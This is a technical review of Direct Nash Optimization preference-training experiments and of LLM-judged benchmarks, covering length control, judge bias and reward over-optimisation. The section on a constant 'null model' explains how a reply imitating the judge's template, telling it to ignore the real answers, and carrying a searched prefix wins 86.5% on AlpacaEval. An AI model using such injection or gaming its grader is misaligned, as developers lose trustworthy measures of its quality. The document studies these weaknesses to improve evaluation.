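Before adjusting for length, DNO's win rate was 6.8 points higher than offline DPO's and 5.8 points higher than that of DNO-Restrictive, which trains only on pairs that the teacher's answer wins. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain these leads. Adjusting for length reduces them to 3.1 points and 1.0 point. Rosset and colleagues conclude that it is imperative to train on pairs in which the student's answer beats the teacher's. The unadjusted lead over DNO-Restrictive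 supports this, but the adjusted lead of one point is weak evidence.

The comparison with offline DPO changes several things at once, because offline DPO used answers that other models had written in advance. Rosset and colleagues ran another experiment to isolate the effect of working in rounds. They pooled the pairs from all three rounds of DNO, shuffled them, and trained the starting model on them once. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 18.58%, four points lower than for DNO, even though both runs used the same answers and grades. On MT-Bench the shuffled version scored higher, at 7.70 against 7.48. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many prompts.

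The starting model, Orca-2.5, was also easy to improve without preference data. It had been trained for only one pass over its instruction-tuning data, and two more passes would have raised its length-controlled win rate from 10.76% to 15.90%. Its unadjusted win rate would have risen only from 6.99% to 8.17%.

### Ten times the data

The best-known result, a length-controlled win rate of 33%, comes from a larger run. Rosset and colleagues collected about 600,000 prompts from several public datasets and trained for six rounds, with about 100,000 prompts in each round.

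| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.76% | 6.99% | 6.88 |
| 1 | 8.96% | 10.67% | 6.53 |
| 2 | 14.61% | 16.94% | 7.42 |
| 3 | 21.81% | 26.74% | 7.21 |
| 4 | 22.93% | 29.08% | 7.24 |
| 5 | 32.06% | 34.98% | 6.75 |
| 6 | 33.05% | 34.38% | 6.97 |

They describe this as a gain of 26 points, from 7% to 33%, but only the second figure is adjusted for length. The gain is 22.3 points if both are adjusted and 27.4 if neither is.

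After three rounds, the large run had used about five times as many prompts as the small one, yet its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower (21.81% against 22.59%). Its eventual advantage came from the later rounds. Rosset and colleagues suspect that the number of rounds matters more than the amount of data in each, and this result is consistent with that, although the two runs also used different mixtures of prompts.

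In a later talk for Microsoft Research, Rosset said that the results "do not saturate", but the figures are too uneven to show whether this is true. Most of the late improvement came in round five. In round six, the length-controlled rate rose by one point while the unadjusted rate fell by 0.6.

The overall MT-Bench score hardly changed over the six rounds. The score for the first question of each conversation fell from 7.72 to 7.28, while the score for the follow-up rose from 6.02 to 6.65. The model improved a great deal on one benchmark and very little on another, even though both test open-ended answers and use GPT-4 models as judges.

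### Mathematics and long answers

Rosset and colleagues also ran six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning on the models from the small run. The average score rose from 65.2% to 67.5%, mostly because of a rise from 48.9% to 60.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems fell in every round, from 63.5% to 57.2%, 56.2% and finally 54.2%. When training always preferred the teacher's answer, GSM8K accuracy fell further, to a final 44.8%.

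Of the six tests, only GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, so the average may understate the harm to problem-solving. The large run's prompts included mathematics problems, but Rosset and colleagues report no GSM8K score for that run.

The starting model's answers to the training prompts averaged 162 words. The average jumped to 671 after one round of DNO, then fell to 361 after the second. The rubric's preference for concise answers evidently didn't prevent this. In one example from the paper, the first-round model answers a question about fresh water with a summary and a conclusion that make much the same point, and adds four notes about the limits of its answer. Rosset and colleagues call the spike in length wasted computation and say they wish they could control it better.

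The student also did better on the training grades than on the benchmark. At the start of the third round, its answers averaged 5.25 on the six-point rubric, and the teacher's averaged 4.59. In 64% of the new pairs, the student's answer beat the teacher's. Yet after that round, the student won only 25% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo. The prompts differed, but GPT-4-Turbo both graded the training answers and judged the benchmark, so a high grade on the rubric doesn't reliably predict a win in a direct comparison.

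### The re-implementation

Tsai and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, with GPT-4o as teacher and annotator. They kept the three parts of UltraFeedback and the five samples per prompt. GPT-4o also judged the results against its own answers and those of GPT-4-0613, an older model. Their win rates are therefore not comparable with those of Rosset and colleagues.

| Model | Length-controlled, against GPT-4o | Unadjusted, against GPT-4o | Length-controlled, against GPT-4-0613 | Average length, characters |
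|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, start | 31.7% | 35.5% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 37.6% | 66.4% | 2,173 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 61.4% | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 64.9% | 3,626 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B, start | 6.8% | 5.5% | 18.4% | 1,375 |
| Offline DPO | 7.1% | 5.9% | 23.3% | 1,465 |
| DNO, round 1 | 9.9% | 10.6% | 33.6% | 2,424 |
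| DNO, round 2 | 13.6% | 13.5% | 38.7% | 5,365 |
| DNO, round 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 38.2% | 7,506 |

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) clearly raised the AlpacaEval scores of two models that its inventors hadn't used, a Mistral model and a Llama model. Against GPT-4o, both models' scores rose in every round. Against GPT-4-0613, Mistral stopped improving after the second round, and Llama scored higher on the length-controlled measure with offline DPO than after either of the first two rounds of DNO.

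The answers grew longer again, and Mistral's final answers were more than five times as long as its original ones. About 5% of Llama's final answers reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, so some of them were cut off. Tsai and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened with Mistral.

The tuned Llama 8B model also scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which reached 41.4% against GPT-4o with length control and 39.9% without it. Tsai and colleagues warn against concluding much from this. On the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with SimPO also beat its 70-billion-parameter counterpart, by 44.7% to 34.4%, so a small model can evidently beat a larger one on this benchmark without Direct Nash Optimization.

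Each result comes from a single training run. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates, and the choice between them changed win rates against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points, as much as many of the differences between methods. They tried the same two rates for offline DPO, but a more careful search might have changed its ranking.

Instruction tuning on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers before DNO left Llama's final length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o almost the same, at 44.9%, but lowered Mistral's from 18.4% to 12.6%. Many of those answers came from 2023 models, so imitating them may have made the starting point worse.

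### Open-weight annotators

In another set of runs, larger open-weight models replaced GPT-4o as the annotator. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct graded for Llama 8B, and Mistral Large 2 graded for Mistral 7B. The final length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o were 40.1% for Llama and 16.3% for Mistral. These runs kept 62% and 82%, respectively, of the gains made with GPT-4o as annotator. Against GPT-4-0613, the Llama run kept only 45% of the gain, while the Mistral run did slightly better than its GPT-4o-annotated counterpart.

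These figures show that the grading doesn't require a proprietary model, but the whole procedure may still need one, because Tsai and colleagues didn't record which model wrote the gold responses in these runs. The Mistral run made almost all its gains in the first round (16.4%) and none in the next two. Mistral Large formatted its grades less consistently than the other annotators, which may have made some pairs unusable, but nobody counted how many.

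The five-point loss for Llama has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4o may grade more accurately, or training on its grades may teach the student to write in a way that GPT-4o scores highly as a judge.

### Which parts of the procedure matter

Tsai and colleagues removed or changed parts of the procedure in further runs with Llama 8B. All of these runs used GPT-4o as the annotator. The run without earlier pairs started from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, so the fair comparison is with the run in the fifth row, which had the same starting point.

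| Version | Length-controlled, against GPT-4o | Unadjusted, against GPT-4o | Unadjusted, against GPT-4-0613 | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 5,324 |
| No gold responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 66.2% | 2,648 |
| Teacher always preferred | 35.2% | 42.0% | 66.8% | 3,207 |
| DNO-Restrictive | 38.0% | 38.6% | 60.5% | 4,802 |
| Instruction tuning first, with earlier pairs | 44.9% | 45.1% | 69.3% | 4,342 |
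| Instruction tuning first, no earlier pairs | 35.0% | 41.6% | 67.5% | 2,489 |

Every part of the procedure seems important when win rates are adjusted for length, but the unadjusted win rates support this much less. Removing the gold responses lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6.9 points, always preferring the teacher lowered it by 8.7, accepting only the teacher's confirmed wins by 5.9, and leaving out earlier pairs by 9.9. Without length control, removing the gold responses lowered the win rate against GPT-4o by 0.9 points but raised it against GPT-4-0613 by 1.9. Always preferring the teacher did no worse than the full procedure against either opponent.

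The case for the gold responses and the full pair rule therefore depends largely on the length adjustment, which gives odd results in these runs. It lowers the win rate by 6.8 points in the run where the teacher's answer is always preferred. In another run, with one sample per prompt and nearly the same average length (3,251 characters against 3,207), it raises the win rate by 5.2 points. The effects can differ this much because the adjustment depends on how wins vary with length, not just on average length. A difference of seven or eight length-controlled points may therefore be weak evidence of which answers are better. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the adjustment for answers this long.

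The evidence for reusing earlier pairs is somewhat stronger. Leaving them out lowered every measure, and the unadjusted win rate against GPT-4o fell by 3.5 points. But leaving them out also reduced the number of training pairs, so the benefit may come from having more data rather than from training on earlier mistakes again.

In both studies, the full pair rule did best after adjusting for length, DNO-Restrictive came second, and always preferring the teacher did worst. But Rosset and colleagues found that the full rule had a large lead over DNO-Restrictive without length control and almost none with it, whereas Tsai and colleagues found a larger lead with length control (5.9 points) than without it (3.2).

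Sampling more answers per prompt made little difference.

| Samples per prompt | Length-controlled, against GPT-4o | Unadjusted, against GPT-4o | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.9% | 39.7% | 6,733 |
| 3 | 46.0% | 41.4% | 28,346 |
| 5 | 43.9% | 41.8% | 68,524 |
| 7 | 44.2% | 38.8% | 68,819 |

The single-sample run could only pair the student's answer with the teacher's, so it included no comparisons between student answers. It still did as well as the other runs on the length-controlled measure, with a tenth as many pairs as the five-sample run. This comparison is also confounded, because more pairs mean more updates, which could hide a benefit or harm from the extra samples. If the result holds up, developers could avoid most of the work of generating answers.

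### Does a larger margin help?

The theory gives a reason to train only on pairs with a large difference in grade, and both groups tested this in different ways. Rosset and colleagues compared one pass of offline DPO on all 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs with one pass on the 42,000 whose grades differed by at least one point out of ten. The unadjusted win rate was 11.60% with the filtered pairs and 9.60% with all the pairs. This difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, although the filtered run was at a disadvantage because it had fewer updates.

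Tsai and colleagues instead varied the minimum margin within DNO, on the rubric's scale from 0 to 6.

| Minimum margin | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o | Selected pairs | Average grade of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6% | 148,764 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 37.7% | 55,402 | 3.39 |
| 3 | 39.0% | 24,926 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 37.4% | 13,575 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 38.1% | 1,815 | 0.92 |

All five results are within 2.4 points of each other, with no clear trend. The two tests don't contradict each other, since even the smallest margin here excludes ties, and the preferred answer always needs a grade of at least 5. Rosset and colleagues' filter mainly removed near-ties. Discarding those may help, but requiring a bigger gap seems to add little.

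The largest margin used about 1% as many pairs as the smallest and scored 1.5 points higher. The model may learn as much from a few extreme pairs as from many closer ones, or most of the gain at this scale may come from changes in style that a model learns quickly. The sweep isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because changing the margin also changes the number of pairs, the number of updates and the share of teacher wins.

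The run with a margin of two also gives a rough idea of how much results vary. It reached only 37.7%, although it used the same margin and number of samples as the main Llama run (45.3%) and the full procedure in the ablations (43.9%). The gap isn't pure chance, because this run used separate scripts and a limit of 2,000 training steps per round. Implementation details can evidently matter as much as the parts that the ablations removed.

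### What it costs

A three-round run on UltraFeedback needs two GPT-4o requests per prompt, one for the gold response and one to grade all the candidates. Tsai and colleagues recorded about 126,000 requests and 35 to 45 hours in total on four A100 GPUs. In each round, generating answers took three to four hours, grading took about two hours with parallel requests, and training took six to eight hours.

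The large run by Rosset and colleagues was far more expensive. Each of the six rounds cost about $6,000 for sampling and $34,000 for annotation at the prices of the time, or $240,000 in total before training and the teacher's answers. Grading the six answers to one prompt cost 34 cents. Their annotator had to justify each grade in up to 100 words, while Tsai and colleagues asked only for the numbers, which is cheaper but may make the grades less careful. If annotation goes wrong in one round, every later round builds on it, and developers have to go back and pay to repeat the work.

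### What neither study tested

Neither study shows that Direct Nash Optimization handles intransitive preferences better than a method based on scores. Both used grades as training data, and grades can't represent a cycle of preferences. Neither study tested replacing the annotator with a Bradley–Terry reward model while changing nothing else.

The papers also don't report how often each round's policy beats the previous one, which is what the improvement guarantee concerns. Neither group asked people to compare the final answers.

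Direct Nash Optimization also lacks a good test against online DPO. Tsai and colleagues ran online DPO, but the result was worse than the starting model after a brief search for a learning rate, and they draw no conclusion from it. Their version of Direct Nash Optimization without gold responses, which is close to online DPO, beat the starting model by 5.3 length-controlled points. Much of the method's benefit may therefore come from fresh samples and a capable annotator, which online DPO also uses.

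*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) trains a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same 4-billion-parameter base, on the same pairs, and uses each to choose among 128 answers to a prompt. This isolates the effect of the type of preference model on selecting answers, but not on training a policy. The paper also fine-tunes a model with Nash-MD and finds that, at this scale and training budget, choosing answers with the preference model works better than fine-tuning on it.

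Repeated runs at several settings would matter just as much. Nan and colleagues did such runs with INPO and their own method, DENPO, on Llama 3 8B Instruct. At one step size, INPO scored below the starting model on all four measures in every run, while DENPO stayed above it. They also tested XPO, a version of online DPO with an added incentive to explore, but they did not test Direct Nash Optimization.

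## Judging the trained model

The most direct test of a trained model is to have people compare its answers with another model's. Chatbot Arena does this on a large scale. Visitors to its website send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. But collecting enough votes on a new model typically takes weeks or months, as Zheng, Pang and colleagues note in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024). Researchers therefore mostly rely on benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers.

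| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge does | Usual opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 instructions, typical of requests to an early chatbot demo | Compares two answers | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena | Compares two answers | GPT-4-0314 |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions with follow-ups | Grades each answer from 1 to 10 | None |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is normally both the judge and the opponent. It gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities over all prompts is the win rate.

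### How length control works

GPT-4 Turbo tends to favour longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins on prompt x) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(Δ/SD) + ψ · γ_x )

Here θ is the model's general strength and Δ is how much longer its answer is than the opponent's. SD is the standard deviation of these differences, and tanh limits the effect of extreme ones. γ_x describes the difficulty of the prompt and comes from a joint fit to all the models on the leaderboard. The other parameters are fitted separately for each model. The length-controlled win rate is the average of σ(θ + ψ·γ_x), which leaves out the length term.

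Suppose θ + ψ·γ_x is −0.4 on some prompt, φ is 0.8, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 ≈ 0.61, so the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.21), or 55%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

Adjusting win rates for length helps. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers, its raw win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. This correlation is good evidence for using the length-controlled rate to rank very different models, but weaker evidence for using it to choose between two versions of the same model.

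The regression can fail when a model's answers are all much longer than the opponent's. If they are 3,000 characters longer on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000, tanh(Δ/SD) is between 0.96 and 1 on most prompts. A nearly constant length term is hard to distinguish from θ, so some of the benefit of length may remain in the score. This is a particular concern with methods that make answers several times longer.

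Another weakness is that models don't choose lengths at random. A long answer may win because it contains necessary detail, and the regression can wrongly treat this as length bias. Dubois and colleagues also found that they could cheat the metric by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the opponent's and about as long. This gave a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled rate of 25.9%. A mild penalty on φ, now part of the method, reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. Ordinary instructions can still change the score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

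### Which benchmarks are still useful

Research on preference training still uses these tests in 2026. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses all three benchmarks in the table. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (July 2026) combines AlpacaEval 2.0 with three smaller sets of 80 to 200 prompts.

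*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, replaces GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 as the AlpacaEval judge to make the benchmark more reliable and cut its cost by about 90%. Scores from different judges aren't comparable, even on the same benchmark. The report also says that a small lab has an incentive to maximise scores on such benchmarks, although the Olmo developers don't love the style of the answers that score well.

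There seems to be no direct test from 2026 of how well AlpacaEval separates current models. It can still separate small research models that win 20% to 60% of comparisons, but its fixed opponent from 2023 is a poor test of much stronger models. If one model is better than another by 0.2 in log-odds, their win rates differ by 5 points when both are near 50%, which is two standard errors with 805 prompts. Near 95%, they differ by only 0.9 points, or 0.8 standard errors. By October 2024, the highest length-controlled score submitted to the leaderboard was 78.5%, though the highest verified score was 57.5%.

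*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) recommends Arena-Hard for strong models because it detects smaller differences. But the usual opponent on Arena-Hard is even older, and the best score against it had reached 82.6% by the same date. A stronger opponent would help with this problem more than length control does.

### When the grader is also the judge

GPT-4o was the teacher, annotator, opponent and judge in the main runs of Direct Nash Optimization by Tsai and colleagues. In each round, GPT-4o's answer was the preferred one in 23% to 67% of the new pairs. A model trained this way may learn to write better answers, or just answers that GPT-4o rates highly.

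Li, Sun and colleagues measured this kind of bias in *Preference Leakage* (2025). They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B to imitate each set of answers. The same three models then judged the trained copies against one another on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

Their leakage score measures how far a student's win rate from its own teacher is above the average of its win rates from the two students' teachers. It divides this difference by that average, then takes the mean over the two students. For example, if each teacher gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other student 38%, each student's average is 50% and the score is 12/50 = 24%. A score of 24% here means that each student's win rate from its own teacher is 12 percentage points above its average, not 24.

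| Relation between the data's source and the judge | Training | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Imitation | 23.6% |
| Source trained on the judge's answers | Imitation | 19.3% or 22.3% |
| Same family and series | Imitation | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | Imitation | 2.8% |
| Same model | DPO on its verdicts | 5.2% |

These results are for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Across all student-teacher combinations in the main experiment, the score ranged from −0.1% to 27.9%. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. That doesn't prove those judges are fair, because two judges with the same bias would also agree. A high score doesn't show which judge is right, either.

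The DPO result is the closest to the methods in this report. In an even match, leakage of 5.2% would put a student's win rate under its own annotator less than 3 points above its average win rate under the two judges. Direct Nash Optimization also trains on the teacher's own text, so its leakage could be larger, but Li and colleagues didn't test that combination.

Much of the bias seems to come from style. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers. Removing stylistic features lowered the bias score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The judges could rarely identify their own students' answers, so telling them not to favour those students may not help. In a test against human verdicts, prompting left the bias about the same, while calibration on a separate set of examples reduced it from 17.8 to 7.3.

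Changing the judge doesn't always change the ranking. Dubois and colleagues ranked five models using GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges and got the same order each time. Individual win rates differed by up to 17 points between judges, but the models were far enough apart to stay in the same order. Two training methods whose scores differ by three points might switch places under a different judge.

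### A constant answer that wins 86.5%

Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that gives the same reply to every prompt. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. These results were higher than those of the best ordinary models of the time.

The text works by imitating the format of the judge's instructions. It includes an instruction to ignore the earlier answers, followed by a fake task, "Output nothing", with two empty answers. The judge compares these instead of the real answers, and the arrangement exploits its tendency to prefer the first of two identical answers. This gave a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. Zheng and colleagues raised it to 86.5% by adding a string of characters to the front, which they found by searching with UltraFeedback prompts instead of the benchmark's own. The raw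 win rate for this version was only 76.9%, and length control increased it because the text was short.

The result proves that a model can score high without being useful, but not that ordinary preference training finds the same trick. Persuasive constant answers, such as a claim to meet all the grading criteria, won less than 1% of comparisons. Training could reinforce an answer that confuses the judge only after the policy had written one. Developers can check for such answers by reading a sample of the winning ones and judging them again with a different template.

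### Over-optimisation

Ordinary training can exploit an annotator in less obvious ways. A policy learns to produce whatever the annotator grades highly, including answers it grades highly by mistake. Further training can then raise the policy's win rate under the annotator while making its answers worse in people's judgment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimised a policy against the second model and tracked the gold score. Sun and colleagues used much the same design in the RPO experiments, where the learned grader's rewards kept rising as the true grader's fell.

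Basic DPO can also over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

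They fitted the win rates with a formula from the earlier work on reward models:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

When a and b are positive, quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The formula returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the data are stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than that it follows this exact formula.

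The decline is hard to detect from training statistics. For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs predicted the win rate. Penalising length didn't prevent over-optimisation. One cause of over-optimisation is that the loss places no direct limit on the probability of answers missing from the data. Suppose the data contain one verdict for a over b and one for b over a. The DPO loss is lowest when a and b have equal implicit rewards, which is possible even if the policy nearly always writes an unseen answer c.

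Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the problem to DPO's built-in penalty. It approximates the KL penalty only while the policy stays close to the model that produced the answers. Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] · [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

with a limit on extreme values. If both answers have become half as likely, the pair gets a quarter of its original weight. They report that this reduces over-optimisation, especially when β is small. They also cite experiments in which methods with fresh samples deteriorated less than offline ones, but still deteriorated.

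According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review, repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but helps less with each round. It is therefore worth saving several checkpoints and plotting their win rates against KL under both the annotator and an independent judge. If the annotator's curve keeps rising after the judge's starts to fall, developers should use an earlier checkpoint.

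### How small a gap can 805 prompts show?

The final Llama model in the Direct Nash Optimization runs by Tsai and colleagues won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one, for a raw win rate of 48.26%. Its standard error is

√(0.4826 × 0.5174 / 805) ≈ 0.0176

or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 44.8% to 51.7%, so the result is compatible with an even match.

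Comparing two such models adds the uncertainty of the second evaluation. If the evaluations were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 1.76 × √2 ≈ 2.5 points, and the gap would have to be at least about 4.9 points to be significant at the 5% level. A smaller gap could still be real, but one test of this size wouldn't establish it.

But the two models answer the same prompts, so a paired analysis is usually more precise. It uses only the prompts on which one model beats the opponent and the other doesn't. If these make up 30% of the prompts, the standard error of a small gap is about √(0.30/805), or 1.9 points, and the smallest significant gap is about 3.8 points. If they make up 10%, the smallest significant gap is about 2.2 points.

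To estimate the uncertainty of length-controlled win rates, one can resample the prompts many times and repeat the regression on each sample. AlpacaEval's own standard error isn't a substitute. Tsai and colleagues, who got values of at most 0.26 points, point out that it measures only the error of the regression fit.

None of these calculations includes differences between training runs. Suppose repeated runs of each method have a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run per method and the 30% figure above, the smallest significant gap grows from 3.8 to about 6.7 points. With five runs per method, it is roughly 4.5 points. More runs and more prompts are both necessary because each reduces a different source of error, but neither corrects a biased judge.

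### A fair comparison of data forms

To compare training on pairs, rankings, grades and good-or-bad labels, developers could sample four answers to each of 10,000 prompts from the model that every method will tune. One annotator would grade all 40,000 answers, and software would convert the grades into the other three formats. The methods would then differ only in their loss functions and in the information that the conversions discard.

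Deciding which kind of judgement to buy requires a different test, in which each kind gets the same annotation budget. At the 2023 prices in the study by Bansal and colleagues, $240 would buy about 40,000 grades or 18,500 comparisons. The comparisons would cover fewer than two of the six pairs for each prompt.

The number of updates also has to match. If every batch contains eight prompts with all their answers, one pass takes 1,250 updates whether the batch supplies 32 labels, 48 pairs or eight lists. The learning rate and β don't have to match, since KTO usually needs a higher learning rate than DPO. It is fairer to give each method the same number of tuning runs and choose its settings on separate prompts.

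Those prompts shouldn't overlap with the final test either. Tsai and colleagues found 13 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions word for word in their UltraFeedback data. That is too few to explain large gains, but they are easy to remove before training.

To evaluate the model, developers should use a judge from a company that supplied neither the answers nor the grades, and show it each pair in both orders. People should also compare a sample of the pairs. With 400 comparisons, the win rate from their judgments has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a large disagreement with the judge.

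Length control is more convincing alongside a comparison of answers with similar lengths. Evaluators can get such answers by asking both models for the same number of words and checking that they comply. Selecting only the prompts on which the models' answers already match in length takes less work, but those prompts may not be typical. Tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge are also necessary, because a model can improve on AlpacaEval while getting worse at mathematics, as happened in the original Direct Nash Optimization runs.

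Models trained with general-preference methods need to be tested against several opponents, such as the starting model, a model trained with scores, earlier checkpoints and a policy trained specifically to beat the model under test. In the cycle with win rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, a policy that always answers a wins 90% of the time against one that always answers b and 30% against one that always answers c, an average of 60%. The equilibrium policy averages only 50% against the same opponents but is much harder to exploit. Evaluations should therefore report the lowest win rate, here 30%, next to the average.

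Finally, the test should include prompts with known cycles. Developers can create them with an artificial annotator that follows a fixed rule, such as choosing whichever answer is better on two of three criteria. They can then calculate the equilibrium and measure how far each trained policy is from it. A matching set without cycles would show whether a general-preference method gains because it handles cycles or because it trains better. To find out whether the gain matters to users, developers would have to repeat the test on cycles confirmed in people's own verdicts.
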